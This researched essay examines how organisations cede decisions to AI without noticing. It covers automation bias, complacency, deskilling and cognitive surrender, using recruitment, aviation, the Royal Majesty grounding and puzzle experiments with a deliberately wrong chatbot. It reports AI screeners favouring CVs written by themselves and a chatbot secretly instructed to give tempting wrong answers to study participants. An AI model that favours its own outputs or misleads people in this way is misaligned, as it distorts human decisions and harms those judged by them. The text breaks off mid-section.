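# Human judgement and automated trust: how organisations can resist persuasion by AI and avoid ceding decisions unnoticed

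## What does it mean to cede a decision to a machine without noticing?

An organisation cedes a decision without noticing when a machine's output settles the outcome in practice, even though a person still signs it off and nobody chose to hand the decision over. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare many decisions that people then approve, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to and which supplier to choose. Researchers have studied reliance on automated advice for decades, first in aviation and medicine. Their main concern has been over-reliance, where people stop checking things themselves once a machine has given an answer. Hiring is a useful example because the work falls into steps and researchers have asked recruiters about each one.

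### A recruiter approves a shortlist

The recruiter in this example is a composite. She works at a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, figures taken from *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Most of her habits come from *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 US recruiters' use of generative AI. No single firm in either work did everything that follows.

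Before anyone applies for a job, a hiring manager describes it in a meeting, and an AI tool transcribes the conversation and drafts the job description, the interview questions and the rubric interviewers use to score candidates. A director of recruitment who works this way told Surati and colleagues that "we don't have to do too much beyond that". His team once used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that item seven did not belong there, and the team ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. The team had let the tool's draft determine what counted as being good at the job the manager had described.

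Applications pass through two filters. The first removes people without the right to work in the UK, using a yes/no question that the company chose and anyone can read. The second uses AI to compare the remaining CVs with the job description, but gives the recruiter no rule to read. One recruiter interviewed said she did not necessarily have to double-check whom her filter removed. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them to interview "almost blindly". She said she still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it.

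Next the tool scores the remaining candidates red, amber or green. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens, opens some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as automated decisions, although a human clicked the button. The employer may have set the weights behind the score, but the score can also reflect criteria that nobody set, such as whether a candidate used the same chatbot as the employer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated pools of ten CV summaries, with one version written by a human and one by the screening model for each of five candidates. The content was the same, so an unbiased screener would have picked both kinds equally often, but the model tended to shortlist its own writing. *AI evaluators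 favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar effect, independent of the candidate's quality.

After the interviews, an AI note-taker summarises each conversation and the recruiter pastes the summary into the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts exist, but one recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to them. She then approves the list and is recorded as the approver.

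She had full formal authority, since she could have changed any of it. Her influence is a separate matter, which can be tested by swapping the machine's output for another and seeing whether the outcome changes. By that test, she had some influence over the order of the greens and almost none over the reds. This is why Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. Their evidence comes from what recruiters recalled in interviews, so it shows how the work is done but not how many hires would have gone differently.

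*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States chose job candidates for interview. For each job, participants had a short description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three candidates. Four of the CVs were equally strong, two from white candidates and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates; the fifth candidate was unqualified. With no AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. The recommendations could still shift choices substantially among participants who said the advice was poor or did not matter to them. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and following a recommendation is a reasonable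 way to choose between equally strong CVs. The skew becomes visible only when someone adds up many such choices, which no single reviewer does.

Tony Bader, co-founder and chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, names the gap between authority and influence in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). People still visibly choose, he argues, but technology arranges the conditions in which they do so. A signature shows who is accountable but not who shaped the decision. Bader expects firms that work this way to become efficient in familiar conditions but fragile when conditions change, because staff lose the expertise to recognise exceptions and teams converge on the same assumptions. He wants firms to record what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. His description fits what Surati and colleagues heard, but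 the article is an executive's commentary and cites no study that tests the prediction of fragility.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the recruiter's work |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | The person who must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect (often called the "human in the loop") | The recruiter, who approves the shortlist before invitations go out |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of seeking out and weighing other information | She invites a candidate because the label is green and leaves the CV unread |
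| Automation complacency | Monitoring an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants | She opens a handful of rejected files a year, although the filter makes mistakes every week |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | Two jobs on a CV have impossible dates, the tool gives no warning, and she misses it |
| Commission error | Following a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it | She rejects a "red" candidate whose answers, open on the same screen, meet every requirement |
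| Deference | Adopting the machine's answer as one's own, whether or not that is wise | She sends the tool's ranking to the hiring manager as her own |
| Calibrated reliance | Following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | She accepts its scores for school-leavers, where they hold up, and overrides them for career-changers, whom it underrates |

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the two kinds of error happen when people rely on this one and the machine is wrong.

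*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency by three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than a proper standard requires, and performance fails as a result. The literature does not fully separate complacency from automation bias, and that paper counts omission and commission errors among the results of complacency as well. How often a person should check depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that 2 in every 100 of a hiring filter's rejections are wrong. A recruiter who opens ten rejected files at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one mistake, and if she opens a hundred, her chance rises to about 87%.

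Deference is the neutral term in the table. A recruiter benefits from deferring to an accurate score, and ignoring one is a mistake that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, describes as algorithm aversion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states that getting deference right requires trust to match the tool's actual reliability. A reviewer who has never seen the tool's error rate can meet that condition only by luck.

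### Inattention, persuasion and loss of ability

Judgement can pass from the recruiter to the machine because nobody checks its answer, because she checks but is persuaded by it, or because she checks but can no longer tell whether it is right. Research on automation bias separates inattention from persuasion. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) note that users of a hiring dashboard may follow wrong advice blindly, or may look up the necessary information and still follow it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give matching causes in the *International AI Safety Report*, where people either overlook the signs of an error or take the system's judgement to be better than their own.

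The recruiter is inattentive when she only glances at the red candidates. At its extreme, inattention becomes what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition and deliberation. The recruiter does not notice her inattention because nothing reminds her of it. When she rejects a good candidate, the candidate takes a job elsewhere and she never learns of the mistake. The company's log shows the same click under her name whether she thought for ten minutes or one second.

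Persuasion happens only when a reviewer is doing her job. For example, a recruiter reads a CV and thinks it strong, then reads an AI summary that finds "limited evidence of leadership" and marks the candidate down. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, defines "negative consultation" as a case in which a person gives up a correct first judgement for a wrong output from the system. Counting such cases requires knowing the first judgement, which a hiring system doesn't keep if it stores only the final decision. The recruiter may not remember it either. She has reasons for her new view and regards it as her own. The participants whom Wilson and colleagues studied saw recommendations without arguments, and Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify the traces of AI bias in their own decisions.

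Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a machine, comes later and is harder to see. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she pastes descriptions of unfamiliar technologies into ChatGPT and has it write her screening questions. She acknowledged, "really, I'm just reading from a prompter". She can compare a candidate's answer about a database with the AI's model answer, but if the model answer is wrong, she has nothing to check it against. People who lose a skill this way also lose the ability to spot the errors it would have revealed, yet they still look diligent on paper because they open every file and spend a normal time on each.

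Many organisations would look at the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes. If the recruiter overrides 1% of the tool's scores, the tool may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading, been persuaded by its summaries, or lost the knowledge she needs to object. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to know what she thought before she saw the score and what the right answer was, and an ordinary approval log records neither.

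### Ceding and delegating

An organisation can also give a decision to a machine on purpose. The right-to-work question is a small example, in which someone with the authority chose the rule, its scope is plain, and the company can withdraw it at any time. The same conditions apply more strictly when the system is more capable. Someone has to decide which cases it will settle, monitor how it does, and keep enough people who can do the work to take it back. The ICO lets employers choose between giving every candidate a real human review and declaring the decision automated, with the safeguards the law then requires. The employers who worried the regulator had done neither, because they believed their tools only supported decisions.

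Deliberately delegating a decision to AI may be the better choice. In two hiring experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by CV screening. The reports seemed most useful for early-career technical jobs, where CVs give little information. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which used data from a working recruitment platform, found that recruiters who searched for themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than AI-only matching did, and fairer still when they deliberated more. A company that knows it is delegating can weigh such results for its own jobs.

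If the machine's shortlist is better, failing to notice that the machine chose it may do no harm with this year's candidates. But a company that does not know it has handed over the decision has no reason to check whether the tool still works when the jobs or the applicants change, and has nobody responsible for checking.

### How widely organisations use AI in decisions

In OECD countries with available data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023 (OECD, 2026). The 2025 share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as reported by TechInformed, put the share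 at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025.

These figures cover any use, including drafting emails. Surveys of "algorithmic management", meaning software that automates or supports managers' tasks, come closer to measuring use in decisions, though much of that software is simpler than current AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* surveyed firms in six countries and found that adoption averaged 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and was 40% in Japan. Adoption was 90% in the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary of the same survey by the trade union body TUAC. Managers thought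 the tools improved their decisions but worried about unclear accountability.

Other estimates vary widely. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one survey in which 14.5% of firms use algorithmic management and two others in which it affects 42.3% and 51.3% of workers. The surveys differ in wording and in what they count. EPRS also notes that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. This is the arrangement in which managers can cede a decision without noticing.

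No survey counts the decisions that organisations have ceded unnoticed, and one could hardly do so, because the people answering would not know. The nearest evidence is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which looked at how recruitment was done and draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought they were using decision support, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the exercise was not an audit, so it gives no rate for the economy as a whole.

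## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

People stop checking a machine that is usually right because checking takes attention, seldom turns up a mistake and competes with other work. Psychologists worked this out from the early 1990s onwards, mostly in flight simulators and simulated control rooms. In these settings, unlike in a recruiter's office, the experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can record whether the person looked for it. The experiments give strong evidence that competing work draws attention away from the machine, but weaker evidence that people check less the longer it runs without a mistake.

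### Skitka's flight simulation

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same work without one. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on its route.

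Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on 6 others, so it was right 88% of the time.

| Events | Students with the aid (average) | Students without it (average) |
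|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 directives followed | No aid, so no directive |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students without the aid noticed almost all of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed about two-fifths of them, which are called omission errors. Commission errors were even more common. The aided students followed 65% of the wrong directives, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

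The aided students still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. An organisation that valued every event equally would be right to keep the aid. But more than half of the aided students' mistakes fell on the 12 events where the aid had failed. Their average score was almost exactly the aid's own 88%, so adding a person with perfect instruments had barely improved on the aid alone.

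The students as a group underrated the aid, so excessive trust does not seem to explain their mistakes. In a questionnaire after the flights, they put its reliability at about 81% on average, when it was really 94%. They all remembered that the gauges and map were accurate, so they had good reason to check them. Some may have trusted the aid more while they were flying than when they filled in the form. Differences in trust between students did matter a little. Skitka's table of correlations indicates that those who estimated more failures made fewer errors, although she describes the reverse in the text. A company that surveyed these students about their trust in the aid would have found them sceptical, but would have learned little about whether they checked it.

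### Divided attention and steady performance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how competing tasks affect checking. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

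After about 20 minutes, a large gap opened between the groups. Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. In a further experiment, people whose only job was to monitor the system caught nearly all the failures, whether or not its reliability varied. People could evidently spot the failures, but those with three jobs had put their attention elsewhere. Some people in the constant group had an unreliable routine, so the gap between the groups also suggests that consistent reliability can make people less watchful even when the machine is not especially good.

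Having only one task does not always protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart traces. Whether it occurs may depend on how hard the answer is to check. Anyone can see that a gauge is in the red zone, but checking a machine's reading of a scan means making the diagnosis again. Reviewing a CV is closer to reading a scan, and the recruiter usually has other work waiting as well.

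### The first failure

In practice, a good system may run for months before it makes a serious mistake, so how people respond to a single failure matters more than an average over many. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this response in engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the system's readings. The researchers had trained the students to diagnose every fault themselves and warned them to check the aid.

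In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. The results did not differ significantly between aids that only diagnosed the fault, aids that also recommended a repair, and aids that carried out the repair once the student had confirmed it. The proportion of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies a good deal between studies. It was 21% and 75% in two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite.

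According to the computer logs from the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. To find out what had happened, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow on the screen was much lower.

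The numbers are small, but they suggest that even a log of every file a reviewer opened would not prove that she took in their contents.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. In a simulated engine fire that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of crews using a traditional checklist. Aviation Today reports simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

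### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) retells the voyage from the crew's point of view.

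Within about an hour of the ship's departure from Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its compass and speed, without accounting for drift. It sounded an alarm for less than a second and displayed two short codes, which stayed on the screen for the remaining 34 hours. The receiver labelled its estimates the same way as real satellite positions, so the autopilot could not distinguish them. As a safeguard, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own estimate. But it regularly reset that estimate from the GPS, so the two always agreed and the safeguard never raised an alarm.

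The officers still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS, so the chart repeated the GPS's error. The bridge also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, but the officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS broke down. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, told investigators that he did not normally check the GPS against Loran-C.

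On the last evening, the officers had several signs that something was wrong. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar. Lookouts later reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action. He then told the master that he had seen the next buoy, when the ship was miles from it.

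The chief officer's mistake shows how a wrong output can change how people interpret other evidence. He did look for something to confirm the ship's position, but the GPS reading had already shaped what he expected to see, so he took an ambiguous target as confirmation. An organisation runs the same risk when its reviewer reads the AI's summary before checking it against the file.

### How uneventful experience feeds back

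*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines complacency and automation bias in a single model centred on attention. In this model, attention depends on the person, the machine and the situation. Someone who tends to trust machines, has a consistently reliable one and is busy with other tasks is likely to pay it less attention. They may not open the underlying information, or may open it and take little in. Either way, they lose track of the true state of whatever they are supervising. This has no visible effect while the machine is right, but when it fails, the person makes an omission or a commission error.

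Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which each outcome affects how the person behaves next time. Each time the machine is right, trust rises a little and the person puts less effort into checking. If this does no harm, the person learns that it was safe and reduces the effort again. A failure that the person notices lowers trust and draws their attention back to the machine, but this happens less often when the machine is better.

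The second experiment with the life-support system tested both loops. Of the students who had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session, only 4.5% followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail. After the early failure, these students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout, which is further evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to what people do.

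The experiments gave less support to the loop that lowers checking. Students who had worked through 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had worked through five. Among those with no experience of failure, 3 of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 of 22 after five, a difference in the unexpected direction and too small to mean much. In the first experiment, students did open fewer readings over time, but they mostly dropped those that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort. They also point out that a laboratory session compresses into hours something that normally develops over months or years. The Royal Majesty had been in service for three years, and its officers had never known the satellite signal to disappear so completely. A gradual decline in checking over such a period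 is plausible, but these experiments could not have detected it.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

The attentional model describes how checking declines, but it doesn't fully explain why. One possible reason is that people are saving effort. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today, and a machine's answer is a convenient one. If this is right, people should skip more checks when checking is laborious. This happened in the first life-support experiment, where students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Those with the most automated aid tended to skip the active tests that the hardest faults required. However, Skitka's aided students reported working as hard as the unaided ones, and any attention they saved on the gauges did not make them better at steering.

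People may also defer to the machine because they think it knows better than they do. This would explain why some follow it even after seeing evidence against it, which the wish to save effort does not explain. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others in which participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice. Among participants who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they had no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis could report the readings that contradicted it.

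These results are compatible if the explanation depends on whether people can already see the evidence or have to look for it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's earlier work found that belief in the computer's authority strongly predicted whether people followed it when all the contrary information was in plain view. When people had to find the information, their vigilance and effort mattered more. Putting the original CV next to the AI's score therefore makes checking easier for a recruiter who has been skipping it to save time, but it may do little for one who reads the CV and still assumes that the tool has seen something she missed.

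A person who shares a task with a machine may also feel less responsible for it, much as people make less effort in a group. In Skitka's study, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. The correlation with commission errors was 0.66, the strongest in her table. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 39 students who answered after the flights, when some may have been looking for an excuse. Adding a second person is not a simple fix, since students working in pairs in Skitka's next study made about as many omission errors as students working alone.

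### The dispute over "complacency"

Lützhöft and Dekker object that investigators explain accidents by "relying chiefly on human motivational shortcomings", which implies that better motivation would have kept the ship off the shoal. They ask instead why the officers' actions made sense to them at the time. The warning codes were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The officers regularly went to that screen to read the position, and they saw a position there. None of them had worked with an integrated bridge system before joining the ship, and the owners had not bought the training that the manufacturer offered. The signs that mattered are easy to pick out once you know that the ship ran aground, but the officers encountered them among everything else that happened on a watch.

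The objection is strongest where the reasoning is circular. If the accident is the only evidence that the crew checked too little, calling them complacent adds nothing to the description of the accident.

This criticism mostly does not apply to laboratory research. Skitka compared aided and unaided people on identical events, so the difference between 2.44 and 0.18 misses does not depend on hindsight. Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings a full check of each fault required, and counted how many the students opened while the aid was still working properly. In these experiments, "complacency" means falling measurably short of a stated standard. Investigators judging a ship's officer or companies judging a recruiter rarely have such a standard.

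The NTSB was also more even-handed than the criticism implies. Its finding of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance on automation and ends with the second officer's failure to act, but it also includes the company's failure to train its officers and the deficient design of the bridge system. Jovchevski and colleagues would partly agree with Lützhöft and Dekker. They count an error as automation bias only if the person could reasonably have reached the contrary evidence, and they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. By that test, a manager who gives a reviewer 400 applications to approve in an afternoon cannot blame the resulting errors on the reviewer's complacency.

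### When people distrust the machine instead

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whose work Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found that people avoid or override an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Automation researchers had called this problem "disuse" in the 1990s, but most studies of excessive trust paid it little attention.

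Whether people have seen a machine make errors seems to explain much of the difference between the two tendencies. People often begin with high expectations. Most participants in work by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, expected an automated aid to do substantially better than a human assistant before they had seen either perform. Mistakes can then damage trust quickly, particularly when they look elementary. A 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that trust suffers when an aid fails at something its operators find easy. Explaining why an aid might make mistakes can restore trust, sometimes too much. When Dzindolet and colleagues did this, participants trusted the aid more, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

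A loss of trust need not lead to aversion. The students who saw the life-support aid fail early trusted it less and checked it more thoroughly, without taking significantly longer, and this made them better at catching its next mistake. They could test each diagnosis against the readings. Someone given a forecast of how a candidate will perform in two years has nothing similar to check it against, so if they doubt the forecast, they can only accept it or ignore it.

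A recruiter may therefore show both tendencies towards the same tool. She meets the candidates it recommends, so she sees its mistakes among them, and a few absurd recommendations could lead her to disregard its rankings. But she may go on trusting its rejections, because she never learns which of them were wrong.

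## Do people defer in the same way to AI that explains its answers?

People follow wrong answers from AI that explains itself much as they follow a false alarm. The explanation does not reliably help them notice the mistake. The evidence comes mainly from puzzle experiments with the general public and smaller trials with doctors. Most of these studies lasted a single session, so they measure how people respond to wrong advice but not how habits form.

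A cockpit alarm warns of one kind of event, so a pilot can learn how often it fails. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers almost any question, so a recruiter who has found it reliable on employment law has learned little about how well it judges a CV. The model also gives reasons for its answers, whereas a pilot has to work out alone why an alarm went off.

A chatbot's mistakes are also hard to see. The Royal Majesty's receiver at least displayed two codes when it lost the satellites, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Users can mistake this fluency for accuracy or expertise, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). In a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and others, described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because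 its answers "sounded reasonable".

### Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test how far people follow such answers. Each person worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

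Participants with AI could open a chat window beside each puzzle and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, anything. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Nobody had to consult it or accept its answers.

Study 1 compared 121 people who worked without the chatbot with 238 who had access to it. Those with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Their scores include the puzzles on which they never opened it. The gain was larger than the loss, so access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised the average score slightly.

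Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points higher than people without it. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot, so some of those who followed it would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, although it averages the results of people who consulted the chatbot and people who did not.

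Study 2 added time pressure. All 485 participants had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and nearly half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In Study 3, just over half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles people solved in these two studies. "Regular users" are those who opened the chatbot on at least two puzzles.

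| Condition | Puzzle without the chatbot, all participants | Chatbot right, regular users | Chatbot wrong, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

The time limit lowered scores in every column, but regular users in a hurry still did much better with a correct chatbot than people without a time limit did alone. This helps to explain why someone with 400 applications to read would want a chatbot. Time pressure did not make people significantly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

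Payment and feedback had a larger effect on how people treated the advice. With them, the share of wrong answers that participants overrode after consulting the chatbot rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Wrong advice still hurt their performance. Participants given payment and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles they faced alone, but the regular chatbot users among them solved only 40.6% when the chatbot was wrong.

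Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Feedback may account for much of the improvement, because participants could learn from it within minutes that the chatbot was often wrong.

### Who resisted the wrong answers

Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of who followed wrong answers. In the combined data, people whose stated trust was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were nearly two-thirds lower for each standard deviation increase in scores on a short test of fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems), and about half as high for each standard deviation increase in "need for cognition" (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

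Some of these differences were less stable than others. In Study 2 alone, trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but intelligence and need for cognition did not. In Study 1, people who enjoyed effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often, but those who opened it were not reliably better at rejecting its answers. Some of their resistance may therefore have come from consulting the chatbot less.

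The result on trust differs from that of Skitka, whose students underrated their aid but still followed it. However, Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

### Is cognitive surrender something new?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which sits outside the brain and can support or replace the other two. Using AI for support is "offloading", as when an accountant lets a calculator do the sums but decides what to add up. Letting AI replace one's own thinking is "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave say surrender is not always irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

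Shaw and Nave's measurements fit these definitions poorly, because the definitions concern how a person thinks, which the final answer does not reveal. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% they overrode it and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading, and in the remaining 7.1% they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong. Yet someone who works through the chatbot's rationale and finds it convincing has not surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, and someone who rejects the answer and solves the puzzle unaided has not offloaded anything.

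The distinction between surrender and automation bias is also doubtful. Shaw and Nave regard automation bias as specific errors and surrender as a broader disposition to depend on AI. But each puzzle contained everything a person needed to reject the wrong answer, so following it was what research on automation bias calls a commission error. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and treat automation bias itself as a form of deference that interferes with people using their own judgement.

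Study 3 partly tested whether people followed the chatbot only because they thought it was accurate. If so, seeing it fail should have weakened their deference. It did, but a large effect remained. This could mean that surrender is a separate process, or that people had seen only a handful of failures and still expected the chatbot to be right more often than they would be themselves.

The distinction between surrender and offloading may matter more for learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why students retained less after using generative AI, even though calculators and spreadsheets had caused no such decline. On this account, the earlier tools left the reasoning to the student.

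Nobody yet has a good way to detect surrender of judgement outside the laboratory. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, almost all participants reported in surveys that AI helped their teams reach their goals or save time. Surrender did emerge in focus groups, and the researchers concluded that the surveys, especially the closed questions, were the wrong tool for noticing it.

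### Questions without a tempting wrong answer

Trick puzzles could exaggerate deference, because the wrong answer already appeals to people. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six of these questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to a chatbot whose answers were almost always wrong.

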